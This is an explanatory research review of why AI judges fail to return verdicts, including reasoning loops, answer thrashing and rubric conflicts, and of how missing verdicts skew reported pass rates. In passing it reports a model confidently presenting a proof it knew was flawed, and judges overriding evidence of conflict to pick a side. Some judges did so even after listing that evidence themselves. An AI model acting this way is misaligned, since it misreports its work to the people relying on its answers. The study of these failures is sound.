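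*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) measures a similar kind of circling, in which a model resumes from a step it has already rejected. Among failed attempts at AIME 2025 problems, this happened in 83% of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's traces under greedy decoding and 48% under top-p sampling. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 52% and 38%, so much of the circling remained even with random sampling. Counting how often judges return to a verdict they have already rejected would come close to measuring oscillation.

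Duan and colleagues compared 50 looping samples with 50 that did not loop. In the looping samples, words that signal a change of direction, such as "But" and "Wait", were most frequent just before the repetition began. These words also received an unusually large share of the model's *attention*, the weighting that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. Once the repetition began, attention concentrated on the most recent tokens, which were by then copies of each other.

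The researchers conclude that this shift in attention drives statement loops, but their comparison shows only that the shift comes first. A model that is stuck on a puzzle will write "Wait" more often whether or not the word does any harm, and the researchers did not test whether removing such words prevents loops. Numerical loops seem to start differently, when a calculation correctly produces a long run of repeating digits and the model can't stop repeating them.

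### Can software see a loop coming?

Duan and colleagues also built an early-warning system for statement loops. A simple classifier reads the model's internal activations and scores how closely each sentence resembles text from inside a loop. For each sentence, the system subtracts the average score for normal reasoning and adds the result to a running total, which it never lets drop below zero. Isolated odd sentences therefore have little effect, while a long run of loop-like sentences raises the total. The system raises an alarm when the total stays above a threshold for three to five sentences, depending on the model.

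In tests on eight models, the alarm caught 64–76% of loops before the repetition began, with an average warning of about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens. It also went off in 24–34% of normal traces. The researchers call this false-alarm rate low, but their test set contained roughly equal numbers of looping and normal traces. If only 5% of a judge's calls ended in a loop, a system that caught 75% of loops and wrongly flagged 30% of normal traces would raise about 38 correct alarms and 285 false ones in 1,000 calls.

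Predicting trouble from the first few hundred tokens seems harder still. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection...*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) ran R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 200 older AIME problems with greedy decoding. The model was still reasoning at 10,000 tokens on 43.5% of them. A problem's position in the exam, a rough guide to its difficulty, explained less than 19% of the variation in whether runs finished.

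They then ran the problems again and tried to predict which runs would not finish, using the model's activations between tokens 50 and 300. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, these predictions scored between 0.56 and 0.62. Predictions from features of the visible text, such as repeated phrases, scored between 0.53 and 0.60. There may be no useful signal that early if a run goes wrong only when the model reaches an impasse thousands of tokens later.

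### Loops and reasoning that is merely long

A run that reaches its output limit may have been looping, or it may just have needed more tokens. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, estimated the share of each. They tested seven open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on six sets of programming tasks, with greedy decoding and a limit of about 32,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together. They counted a run as an overflow if it reached the limit while the model was still reasoning.

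Overflow rates varied widely by model and task difficulty. Most models rarely overflowed on simple programming tasks, although OpenReason-7B did so on 27.7% of them. On harder tasks, several models overflowed more than half the time. As in the AIME study, larger versions of the same model overflowed less often, and Qwen3-32B almost never overflowed on four of the six sets.

The researchers' loop detector takes the last 64 characters of a trace and searches for their nearest earlier occurrence. The distance between the two occurrences gives a possible length for the repeating unit. The detector then works backwards to measure how far the pattern extends and reports a loop if the repetition covers at least 2,000 characters and three full cycles.

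By this criterion, 94% of the overflowed runs ended in a loop. The share was between 85% and 100% for six of the models and 62% for OLMo3-7B. The remaining 6% either had not finished or were repeating themselves in different words, which the detector doesn't catch. Greedy decoding probably raised the share of loops, since it removes the random sampling that could break a model out of one.

By contrast, the detector found no loop in 99% of the runs that reasoned for more than 16,000 tokens and still answered. This is partly because the detector starts from the end of the trace, so it would miss a model that looped for a while and then escaped. Even so, these runs show that a model can still reach an answer after 16,000 tokens of reasoning.

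The output limit affects what share of cut-off runs are loops. A high limit lets runs that are only long finish, as most of Taşaltı and colleagues' did, so loops make up more of the runs that are still cut off. A judge cut off at 1,024 tokens is therefore much less likely to have been looping than one cut off at 32,000.

### What carries over to judges

Self-reinforcing repetition should affect judges too, because it does not depend on the task. Chen and Wang produced it with ordinary Wikipedia sentences, and Khalifa and colleagues found loops in models that were checking mathematics. Requiring only a short answer does not prevent the problem. In one of Twist and colleagues' task sets, the model only had to supply an input that would make a short program return a given output, yet three of the seven models overflowed often. *AgentVQA* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images and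 video, describes a model that had to answer a question about a video with a single letter but kept writing that the person placed another triangle next to the circle and the triangle.

The loop rates are a poor guide to how often judges loop, because LoopBench contains problems chosen to cause loops, the highest figures come from small open models at low temperatures, and comparing two chatbot replies is usually less work than solving a competition problem. Temperature is the setting most likely to matter in practice. A team might set its judge to temperature 0 to get repeatable verdicts, but open reasoning models looped most at that temperature in the AIME study.

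It is unclear whether the training explanation applies to judges. By analogy with the maze, committing to a verdict would be the hard step and rereading the rubric the easy one, so an unsure judge would keep rereading the rubric. Researchers could test this as they did with OpenThinker3 and QwQ, by cutting a stuck judge's trace just before the loop and having a stronger model continue it. If the stronger model usually reached a verdict, the main cause would be the judge. If it also got stuck, the cause could be the item or the repetitive text already in the trace. Running the stronger model on the same item from the beginning would help distinguish between the two.

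## Does a conflict between two defensible verdicts keep a judge from deciding?

Sometimes the item may keep a judge from finishing. A vague rubric can support two verdicts, and two rules in the same rubric can conflict. One hypothesis is that the judge gets stuck on such items because, whenever it leans towards one verdict, the best remaining objection is the case for the other, and the instructions don't specify when to stop weighing and answer.

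Suppose the pharmacy's rubric has two rules: fail any reply that steers a customer towards a dose, and pass any reply that refers the customer to the packaging. The chatbot replies that most adults follow the dose on the packet, which fits both descriptions. The judge reaches "fail" under the first rule and "pass" under the second, so it needs a reason to rank them. The first rule protects customers from harm, while the second describes this kind of reply more exactly. The rubric doesn't rank safety against exactness either, so the judge may go back to the first rule and start again. A third rule, giving the first priority in any conflict, would let the judge decide on "fail".

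Some contradictions cause a judge no difficulty. *ConInstruct* (2025), a benchmark of conflicting instructions, includes two rules that an email must have exactly five paragraphs of at least 80 words each and at most 300 words in total. Five such paragraphs need at least 400 words, so no email can follow both rules. A judge asked whether an email follows every rule can therefore answer no. The judge would face a conflict only if it had to decide which rule should take priority.

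### Items with more than one reasonable rating

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls a rating task *indeterminate* when more than one rating can be correct. For example, whether a comment is toxic can depend on its cultural context.

They compare two ways of asking for a rating. Under *forced choice*, a rater must pick one option, such as yes or no when asked whether a comment is toxic. Under *response set* elicitation, the rater picks every option that seems reasonable, so "both" becomes a third response. Forced choice loses information because a rater who finds both answers reasonable looks the same as one who is sure.

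The researchers break forced-choice ratings down into three parts: the set of answers each rater would endorse after careful thought, errors such as lapses of attention, and how raters choose when they find several answers reasonable. They write this as *O* = *F*(*E*θ), where θ is the distribution of endorsed answer sets, *E* adds the errors, *F* turns each set into a single choice, and *O* is the distribution of ratings in the dataset.

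The last part can make a judge look worse than it is. Suppose the raters and the judge all find both answers reasonable for certain comments. If the raters answer "yes" to 80% of these comments and the judge answers "no" to 80%, they will agree only 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8), even though they see the comments the same way.

Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity in a dataset of online comments. The judge they selected by a standard comparison with human labels performed 34% worse than the one they selected by allowing for several reasonable ratings. Their work shows why items with two defensible verdicts matter, but it concerns the verdicts judges give, not whether such items delay or prevent a verdict.

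### Do close calls make models reason for longer?

*Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (Davidson, 2025) reports the experiment most similar to a judge deciding a close case. In it, 1,854 people each saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose which post in each pair was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models then judged the same pairs. Davidson varied the slurs at random, so in some pairs one post was plainly more offensive, while in others both posts contained the same slur or neither contained any.

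When the language matched, people took 31% longer to choose, and the models' reasoning grew by 51% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 306% (Qwen 3.5 9B). Because chance determined which pairs matched, the matching must have caused the extra reasoning.

Much of that extra reasoning seems to have gone into finding a tie-breaker. Davidson and two assistants coded 200 summaries of Gemini's reasoning. The summaries mentioned the posts' topics 95% of the time when the slurs matched and 78% of the time when they differed. They also mentioned likes and replies more often when the slurs matched. In one case, Gemini treated 26 likes and an approving reply as a sign that a post could do more harm than the other post, which had two likes. Summaries can leave out repetition, though, so the full reasoning may have been more repetitive than the summaries show.

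Longer reasoning can produce missing verdicts even if the judge is never stuck. Average reasoning length in Davidson's experiment ranged from about 300 tokens for o3 to about 2,100 for Qwen. Under the 1,024-token limit that Bellibatlu and colleagues gave their judges, Qwen would often have been cut off before giving a verdict, mostly on close calls.

Unanswerable questions also lengthen reasoning. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed one necessary number from each of 582 school mathematics problems. The right response was to point out that the number was missing. The table compares average response lengths for the original and altered problems and shows how often each model declined to answer an altered problem or asked for the missing number.

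| Model | Tokens, original | Tokens, number missing | Declined or asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |

In 95.5% of its responses to the altered problems, DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt that the question could be answered, on average by the second step of its reasoning. But it kept rereading the question and guessing what the user might have meant. The word "but" appeared about 49 times per response, up from 7 on the original problems. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) gives three similar cases in which DeepSeek-R1 tried to fill in missing information itself instead of asking for it.

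This is the best support for the idea that nothing prompts the model to commit to an answer, because it found the right response early and didn't settle on it. But it generally did settle on something. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 for the value of *a* with no other information, it reasoned for several minutes and answered 2. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and a question with a missing number is different from a conflict between two good arguments.

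Fan and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards correct answers without doing enough to limit length. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to unanswerable formulas. The Qwen model then wrote longer responses to both kinds of school problem and declined fewer of the altered ones.

*Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar effect when models had to explain how two apparently contradictory statements could both hold. Failed explanations took more tokens on average than successful ones. The choice of model mattered far more. The Qwen 3.5 models used about 60 times as many reasoning tokens as the GPT-5.6 models, so a conflict that uses up one judge's output limit might use little of another's.

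Models don't always reason longer about harder problems. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gave three reasoning models puzzles of increasing complexity. Their reasoning grew longer up to a point and then shorter, although the models were well below their output limits. A judge that can't resolve a conflict might likewise answer early.

### Answer thrashing

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a case of oscillation. During training, the model sometimes switched back and forth between two candidate answers, which Anthropic calls *answer thrashing*. In the published example, the model was calculating the area of a triangle. Its reasoning repeatedly gave 24, but it kept writing 48 as the answer, even after noticing and correcting the mistake. In the end it derived 24 once more and submitted 48 in the next line.

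Anthropic often saw this on problems where the label used to assign training rewards was wrong. In this case, training had rewarded the model for answering 48. Researchers traced the model's internal activity and found that a feature associated with saying "48" was active while the model was still processing the problem. This supports the view that the model had memorised the wrong answer, which then competed with its own calculation.

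In this conflict, unlike the one in the pharmacy example, only one answer was correct, and the model had worked out which. A judge might thrash this way if training had rewarded it for the wrong verdict on similar items, but the model in the published example was solving a problem, not judging.

The Opus 4.6 document doesn't include a rate for thrashing. Its 0.5% figure is an estimate of how often a feature linked to panic and anxiety was active during training, including in many long traces that expressed no distress. In a later document on Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, Anthropic estimated that thrashing occurred in about 0.01% of training transcripts, around 70% less often than in Opus 4.6. That implies a rate of roughly 0.03% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic doesn't expect thrashing to occur at an appreciable rate in ordinary use.

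Mythos Preview usually recovered and gave the right output, but occasionally it returned a null answer, such as an empty list. A judge that did this would leave a missing verdict, but the call would end normally, so a search for calls that hit the output limit would miss it. Anthropic also revised its explanation, because the model sometimes thrashed over other text, such as variable names in code. The cause now seems to be memorised sequences in general, not just wrongly labelled answers.

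The same document describes a longer struggle with an ill-posed task, in which Mythos Preview had to prove an inequality that can't be proved. It soon saw that the problem was underspecified but tried anyway. It said it was giving up, carried on, and went through 56 versions of a proof that covered only a trivial case. Finally, it confidently presented an incorrect proof. Like DeepSeek-R1, it put a great deal of effort into a question with no good answer and still answered it.

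### Judges that see a conflict and pick a side

The strongest evidence against the hypothesis comes from *Cherry-pick Override*, the study of fact-checking judges. It tested four judges on 150 claims that a dataset labels as having conflicting evidence. The judges received evidence for both sides and could answer "conflicting", but they often chose a side.

The instructions strongly encouraged the judges to report conflicts. The prompt listed four situations that call for "conflicting", included a rule against reducing a mixed case to a refutation, and gave three worked examples, all with "conflicting" as the answer. The last column of the table gives the results for a prompt that only named the four permitted verdicts and briefly explained each.

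| Judge | Answered "conflicting" | Chose a side | Chose a side, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 61.3% | 29.3% | 63.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.3% | 30.0% | 64.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 37.3% | 48.0% | 63.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 72.0% | 21.3% | 59.3% |

One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three older judges answered that the evidence refuted the claim, with an average confidence of 96%.

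Only two of the 2,140 requests sent to the four judges, across the main dataset and a second one, produced no usable verdict. Both failures came from Claude Sonnet 5. One response was a refusal to judge a claim with conflicting evidence, and the other was just the word "None". Claude Sonnet 5 did not run out of room while weighing the two sides in either case.

A judge could pick a side because it overlooks the conflict. To check this, the researcher showed each judge the same evidence in a new conversation and asked whether it contained both material support and material refutation. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had chosen a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. On one-sided claims they had judged correctly, they reported a conflict only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively. The other two judges failed a validity check the researcher had set in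 advance, so their answers don't show whether they overlooked the conflict.

In another test, each judge listed the evidence for and against a claim, then received its own list before giving a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra still chose a side on a conflicting claim in 27 cases, and in 18 of them its list contained evidence for the other side. The same was true in 23 of Claude Sonnet 5's 33 cases.

The judge seems to commit to a side in its explanation, before it writes the verdict. In a separate run, gpt-oss-120b wrote a brief explanation and then its verdict, and the researcher recorded the probabilities of possible verdict tokens. For all 57 conflicting claims where it chose a side, "conflicting" was missing from the 20 most likely tokens.

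In the main dataset, judges also chose a side on 9% to 29% of claims with insufficient evidence, so the problem isn't specific to conflict. One possible explanation is that training rewards a confident guess more than an admission of uncertainty, but the study didn't test this.

This evidence has two important limits. First, the researcher switched reasoning off or kept it to a minimum, and the same judges might waver for longer if they could reason at length. Second, the dataset's "conflicting" labels may be unreliable. When two people independently reviewed 20 of the claims for conflicts that the verdict should preserve, one selected three claims and the other selected two different ones. Some verdicts that count as mistakes in the study may therefore have been reasonable.

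More reasoning might not help judges recognise cases on which people disagree. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) tested how well models could predict the spread of human labels on an item. When people disagreed a lot, models trained to reason using rewards for checkable answers predicted the spread significantly worse than models without that training.

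### A model of slow decisions

Psychologists often model a choice between two options as a running balance of evidence. Language models may not weigh evidence this way, but the analogy illustrates how an AI judge could take a very long time to decide without being permanently stuck.

The balance starts at zero. At each step it moves by an average of *v*, plus random noise of size *s*. The judge answers "pass" when the balance reaches +*a* and "fail" when it reaches −*a*. A large *v* means that the item clearly favours one verdict, while a *v* of zero means that the two sides are perfectly matched. The average number of steps before a verdict is (*a*/*v*) tanh(*av*/*s*²), or *a*²/*s*² when *v* is zero. (The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows.)

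With *a* = 10 and *s* = 1, an item with *v* = 0.5 takes about 20 steps on average, and a perfectly balanced item takes 100. The time varies widely between runs. About 37% of runs on the balanced item are still undecided after 100 steps, and about 3% after 300. If each step were an argument of 50 tokens, 46% of these runs would be undecided at a limit of 4,096 tokens, and about 2% at 16,384.

A perfectly balanced item still gets a verdict eventually, because random noise pushes the balance to one boundary or the other. Both verdicts are equally likely, so the judge's indecision would appear as different answers in different runs. Real judges do vary in this way. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges chose the better of two responses or called a tie, and GPT-4o-mini's verdict flip rate ranged from 0% to 46% across questions.

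The model also predicts that the items with the least stable verdicts take longest. At *v* = 0.05, a run takes 92 steps on average and ends in the less favoured verdict 27% of the time. At *v* = 0.5, a run almost never ends in the less favoured verdict. Davidson's results are compatible with this prediction. On the fifth of pairs where a model reasoned most, it chose the same post as the human participant 51–63% of the time, compared with 75–95% on the fifth where it reasoned least. A closer test would compare each judge's own verdicts over repeated runs.

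In the basic model, an argument keeps its weight once the judge has considered it. For each argument to revive the other, as the hypothesis at the start of this section supposes, something must also pull the balance back towards zero. If this pull removes 5% of the balance at every step, the average time to a verdict on a perfectly balanced item rises from 100 steps to about 1,300. The judge could still decide, but few practical step limits would be high enough for it to do so.

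### Telling a slow judge from a stuck one

One way to tell whether a judge is looping or merely slow is to raise the output limit and see how the share of missing verdicts changes. A slow judge will finish if the limit is high enough, but a judge in a true loop will not finish at any limit.

Suppose a share *q* of runs are in true loops and the rest are weighing balanced items, as in the basic model. If *S*(*t*) is the share of the weighing runs that are still undecided at step *t*, the total share without a verdict is *q* + (1 − *q*)*S*(*t*). As the limit rises, *S*(*t*) shrinks towards zero and the total levels off at *q*. After the first few dozen steps, *S*(*t*) is close to 1.27 × exp(−1.23*ts*²/*a*²). With the values above, about 29% of the undecided weighing runs remain undecided after each additional 100 steps.

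| Limit (steps) | All runs weighing balanced items | 37% looping, the rest decided quickly | 20% looping, 80% weighing balanced items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 37% | 50% |
| 200 | 11% | 37% | 29% |
| 300 | 3% | 37% | 23% |
| 400 | 1% | 37% | 21% |

The first two cases look identical at a limit of 100 steps but are easy to tell apart at 200. To compare limits, researchers could run every item once at the highest limit their compute allows, record the step at which each verdict appears, and work out which verdicts a lower limit would have lost.

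A flat curve doesn't prove that the judge is looping. With the 5% pull towards zero, about 80% of runs on balanced items would still be undecided after 300 steps, and the curve would fall so slowly that it could look flat. Researchers would still have to read the unfinished traces.

Two studies tested models that solve problems, not judges, and their results look most like the last column. Most of the runs that were cut off in Taşaltı and colleagues' study finished under a higher limit, while most of the runs that exceeded Twist and colleagues' high limit were looping.

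Varying the limit can separate slow runs from stuck ones, but it can't show that a conflict in the rubric is the cause. To test this, researchers could give a judge the same items twice, once with two conflicting rules and once with the same rules plus a sentence giving one of them priority. If the conflict keeps the judge from deciding, the added sentence should shorten its reasoning and reduce the number of missing verdicts at the same limit. No study appears to have made this comparison.

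## How much can the treatment of missing verdicts change a result?

A team that reports a pass rate must decide how to treat items that have no verdict. It can *drop* them from the calculation or *recode* each one as a pass, a fail or a tie. This choice can determine which of two systems scores higher.

Suppose a judge grades 1,000 replies from each of two chatbots. System A gets 620 passes, 300 fails and 80 missing verdicts. System B gets 640 passes, 350 fails and 10 missing verdicts.

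| Treatment of missing verdicts | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 67.4% | 64.6% | A |
| Count as fail | 62.0% | 64.0% | B |
| Count as tie (half a pass) | 66.0% | 64.5% | A |
| Count as pass | 70.0% | 65.0% | A |

B has more passes than A, but dropping missing verdicts gives A the higher pass rate, because A's passes are then divided by 920 and B's by 990. Counting missing verdicts as fails gives B the higher rate.

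### How far off can the reported rate be?

Let *m* be the share of items with no verdict, *p*_obs the pass rate among items with a verdict, and *p*_miss the pass rate the missing items would have had. The pass rate for all items is then

*p* = (1 − *m*) *p*_obs + *m* *p*_miss

For system A, *m* is 0.08 and *p*_obs is 0.674. *p*_miss is unknown but must be between 0 and 1, so *p* must lie between (1 − *m*) *p*_obs and (1 − *m*) *p*_obs + *m*. That puts A between 62% and 70%, and B between 64% and 65%. The width of the range always equals the missing share. *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (Manski, 2003) derives this range for any yes-or-no outcome. Narrowing the range requires an assumption about the missing values or new information about them.

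The formula also gives the error from dropping missing verdicts, *m* (*p*_obs − *p*_miss). This error is small if few verdicts are missing or if the missing items would have passed at about the same rate as the others. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for judges of AI agents, excluded about 3.3% of its main judge calls because they still had no verdict after two retries. Excluding that many calls can't change an overall pass rate by more than about 3.3 percentage points, although the effect on one judge's results could be larger if the failures were concentrated in its calls.

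*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) applies the same product to answers that models did not finish, multiplying their share by the difference in pass rate between cut-off and finished answers. It flags any result where the product reaches 0.04. This works because the judge still graded the cut-off answers, whereas answers without a verdict have no pass rate to compare.

For a numerical score, the width of the range of possible averages is the missing share times the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores. If a judge scores replies from 1 to 10 and 8% of its scores are missing, the true average could lie anywhere in a range 0.72 points wide.

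Missing verdicts can have a larger effect on metrics that combine several results. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) tested how models reason about preferences, and some of their answers were cut off. On 4,320 tasks, one model's accuracy was 83.5% with the missing answers counted as wrong and 85.7% with them counted as right. That range was 2.1 points, compared with 3.2 points for a stricter score that required correct answers to both tasks in a pair. One missing answer leaves a pair undecided unless the other answer is wrong. The same applies to judges that compare two replies in both orders. If 5% of verdicts go missing independently, almost 10% of pairs will lack at least one.

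These ranges don't include sampling error. With 1,000 replies per system, chance alone could shift the gap between A and B by about 4 points in either direction, so most of the leads in the table could be luck. Ten times as many replies would cut that to about 1.3 points, but A's range would stay 8 points wide if 8% of its verdicts were still missing.

The ranges also assume that every recorded verdict is correct. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) allows for wrong verdicts by using limits on how often a model's labels are correct for each class. As a rough illustration, if up to 5% of A's 920 verdicts were wrong, all in the same direction, A's range would widen from 62–70% to about 57–75%.

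When very few results are missing, reporting the whole range loses almost no precision. *The Organization of Inference* (2026), a study of AI agents on programming tasks, had one missing result in 720 runs. The analysis counted it as a success in one calculation and as a failure in another, which changed the average for its group of 240 runs by 0.42 points.

### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians classify missing data by why it is missing. *The current practice of handling and reporting missing outcome data*, a review of clinical trials, gives the usual definitions.

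Data are *missing completely at random* if their absence is unrelated to any of the data, seen or unseen. For example, a provider's server might fail for ten minutes and lose the judge calls in progress. If the items were judged in random order, the remaining verdicts are a random sample, and dropping the items without verdicts only makes the result less precise.

Data are *missing at random* if recorded features explain their absence, so despite the name, the gaps can follow a strong pattern. Suppose a judge grades 500 English replies, of which 80% deserve a pass, and 500 Greek replies, of which 40% do. It returns a verdict on every English reply but on only half of the Greek ones, and good and bad Greek replies are equally likely to lack a verdict. The true pass rate is 60%, but dropping the replies without verdicts gives 66.7% because most of the remaining replies are English. Calculating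 the pass rate for each language and weighting it by the original number of replies in that language gives 60%.

The recorded feature that predicts missing labels can also be the judge itself. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), a study of judges that are too ready to agree, 9.7% of about 193,000 outputs had no label because the judge's output failed, and smaller judges left more outputs unlabeled. An analyst who knows which judge handled each output can at least correct for this difference between judges.

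Data are *missing not at random* if their absence depends on the unseen value, even among items with the same recorded characteristics. A judge might quickly pass clearly acceptable replies but never reach a verdict on those that break a rule subtly. Dropping the replies without verdicts would then remove mostly ones that should fail, and weighting the rest by language or topic would not correct for their loss.

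The same cause can produce different kinds of missing data. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) lists safety refusals alongside rate limits as missing completely at random, but elsewhere uses items that trigger safety mechanisms as an example of data missing not at random. If refusals depend on an item's topic, the verdicts can't be missing completely at random. They are missing at random if the dataset records the topic and nothing else about the reply affects whether the judge refuses.

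Verdicts lost to oscillation are probably missing not at random. In Davidson's experiment, models reasoned for longer when two posts were closely matched, and a judge that alternates between verdicts is likely to be judging a close case too. Whether a case is close depends on how well the reply meets the rubric, which the missing verdict would have measured and ordinary logs don't record.

Dropping borderline replies could make a system look better or worse than it is. If most replies clearly pass, borderline ones will probably pass less often than average, so dropping them would raise the measured pass rate. On a difficult benchmark where most replies clearly fail, borderline ones could pass more often than average, and dropping them would lower it.

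A team can't tell from the recorded verdicts which kind of missing data it has. Manski notes that no data can refute the assumption that outcomes are missing at random, because the assumption is about values nobody has observed. The best evidence would come from having people grade a random sample of the missing items with the same rubric. If these items passed at a different rate from judged items with the same recorded features, the data would be missing not at random. To link the difference to oscillation, the team would also have to read the reasoning traces and compare oscillating calls with other failures.

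Trace length is a weaker clue. If the pass rate among finished calls falls steadily as traces get longer, calls that hit the output limit may well continue the trend.

### What a hand check can settle

Suppose someone grades a random 20 of A's 80 replies that have no verdict, and 5 pass. If the same proportion holds for all 80, then 20 of them pass and A's pass rate is 64%. That is 3.4 percentage points lower than the rate calculated by dropping those replies, and no better than B's lowest possible rate.

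A sample of 20 is small, so the true proportion could plausibly be from about 11% to 47%, which puts A between 62.9% and 65.8%. The check casts serious doubt on the original 67.4% but doesn't show which chatbot is better. Only 80 replies are missing, so it would be reasonable to grade them all.

The person should also grade some replies that the judge has already graded, to check whether they apply the same standard. A's 64% combines verdicts from both, and if the person is stricter, some of the low pass rate among the replies the judge left ungraded comes from the change of grader.

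Without a hand check, a team can work out how extreme the missing items would have to be to change its conclusion. A can't be ahead of B if fewer than 25% of A's missing replies would pass, and it must be ahead if more than 37.5% would. Between those figures, the answer depends on B's ten missing replies. *A comparison of missing data approaches for linear regression* calls this a "tipping point" analysis. It also notes that a comparison between two groups is more likely to change when the missing values shift the groups in opposite directions, because shifts in the same direction partly cancel.

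Medicine has faced this problem for much longer than AI evaluation. In *Imputation methods for missing outcome data in meta-analysis of clinical trials*, Higgins, White and Wood (2008) reanalysed 17 trials comparing the antipsychotic haloperidol with a placebo. Most trials had few missing outcomes, but one reported outcomes for only 81 of 137 patients, and another for 29 of 58. The table gives the risk ratio, which is the probability of improving on haloperidol divided by the probability of improving on the placebo. Ranges reflect different ways of weighting the trials.

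| Treatment of missing patients | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Drop | 1.57 |
| Count as not improved | 1.88–1.94 |
| Count as improved | 1.16–1.41 |
| Fill in according to the reason | 1.75–1.84 |
| Best case for haloperidol | 2.30–2.56 |
| Worst case for haloperidol | 0.94–1.08 |

Haloperidol was still found to help under every method of handling the missing outcomes except the worst case, but the estimated benefit varied widely. The worst case assumes that every missing patient on haloperidol failed to improve and every one on the placebo improved, which is very unlikely.

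Counting missing outcomes as failures, which seems cautious, made haloperidol look better. The effect depends on which group has more missing outcomes and how the rest of that group fared. Researchers often use this method in studies of quitting smoking, where they assume that people who drop out still smoke. Even there, Higgins and colleagues doubt that everyone who quits smoking reports back.

They recommend using the reasons for missing data when these are available. In the haloperidol trials, they assumed that patients who left because the treatment wasn't working had not improved, and that patients lost for administrative reasons had improved at the same rate as others in their group.

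The same approach could work for judges. If server errors caused 30 of A's 80 missing verdicts, a team could reasonably assume that about 67% of those 30 replies would have passed. That leaves 50 verdicts unexplained and narrows A's range from 62–70% to 64–69%. But A still has only 920 real verdicts, and Higgins and colleagues warn that treating filled-in outcomes as real observations can make a result look more precise than it is.

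A second model could narrow the range further. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) uses imperfect labels from language models as extra information about missing outcomes. In a partly simulated customer-service dataset, simple labels narrowed the ranges by about 89% on average. Methods of this type generally assume that, among items with the same true outcome, the extra label is unrelated to whether the outcome is missing. A second judge would violate that assumption if it made more mistakes on the items where the first judge reaches no verdict.

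### DrugAudit: a ranking that depends on the rule

*DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example with far more missing verdicts. DrugAudit is a set of 3,772 questions about medicines, and DrugClaw is the researchers' own system for answering them from drug databases. In linear mode, DrugClaw retrieves evidence once and writes an answer. In graph mode, it organises the evidence into a graph of claims, reviews its answer and can search again.

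Two judges, Llama-3.1-70B and gpt-oss-120b, compared each answer with a reference answer and returned "Yes", "Partial" or "No", worth 1, 0.5 and 0 points. The average of these points makes up 40% of an overall score called the Evidence Index. The other 60% comes from measures of citation quality that don't involve a judge.

For graph mode, 47% of the Llama judge's verdicts and 50% of the gpt-oss judge's were unparseable. For linear mode, the figures were 30% and 35%. The main results drop these verdicts, but an appendix recalculates the index counting each as "No".

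| System | Llama judge, dropped | Llama judge, counted as "No" | gpt-oss judge, dropped | gpt-oss judge, counted as "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrugClaw, graph mode | 0.632 | 0.504 | 0.623 | 0.489 |
| DrugClaw, linear mode | 0.626 | 0.548 | 0.591 | 0.512 |
| GPT-5 without tools | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.494 | 0.490 |
| Biomni, a biomedical agent | 0.489 | 0.489 | 0.470 | 0.463 |

Graph mode falls from first place to below plain GPT-5 under both judges, although the gap under gpt-oss is only 0.001. Linear mode takes first place. GPT-5's score barely changes because nearly all of its answers received readable verdicts.

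Wang and colleagues defend dropping missing verdicts as standard practice, citing its use in MT-Bench, an influential early benchmark that used AI judges, and in later work. They also point out that one of DrugClaw's two modes comes first under either rule, and that the choice of rule changes only which one.

The second argument is sound because linear mode's lowest possible score, with every missing verdict counted as "No", is still higher than GPT-5's highest possible score, with every missing verdict counted as "Yes".

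Graph mode's answer score describes only about half of the questions, because Wang and colleagues drop missing verdicts from both the numerator and the denominator. They say the missing verdicts therefore leave the headline numbers unaffected, but this defence is weaker for graph mode because the paper's two calculations don't show whether the scored half is typical.

The index also understates the effect on answer scores because most of the index comes from citations. The published figures imply that counting missing verdicts as "No" would lower graph mode's answer score under the Llama judge from 0.685 to about 0.37, while GPT-5's would stay at about 0.40. Linear mode's score would fall from 0.656 to about 0.46, roughly level with DeepEvidence, another research agent. DrugClaw would no longer have a clear lead on answer correctness alone.

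Counting every missing verdict as "No" is also too harsh if any of those answers were right. Under the Llama judge, graph mode would tie with GPT-5 if its missing verdicts averaged 0.05 points, or one "Yes" in every 20. To regain first place from linear mode, it would need an average above about 0.65, assuming missing verdicts were worth the same in both modes. Answers with readable verdicts scored close to that. Hand-grading a random sample of the answers without verdicts would show which assumption is more accurate.

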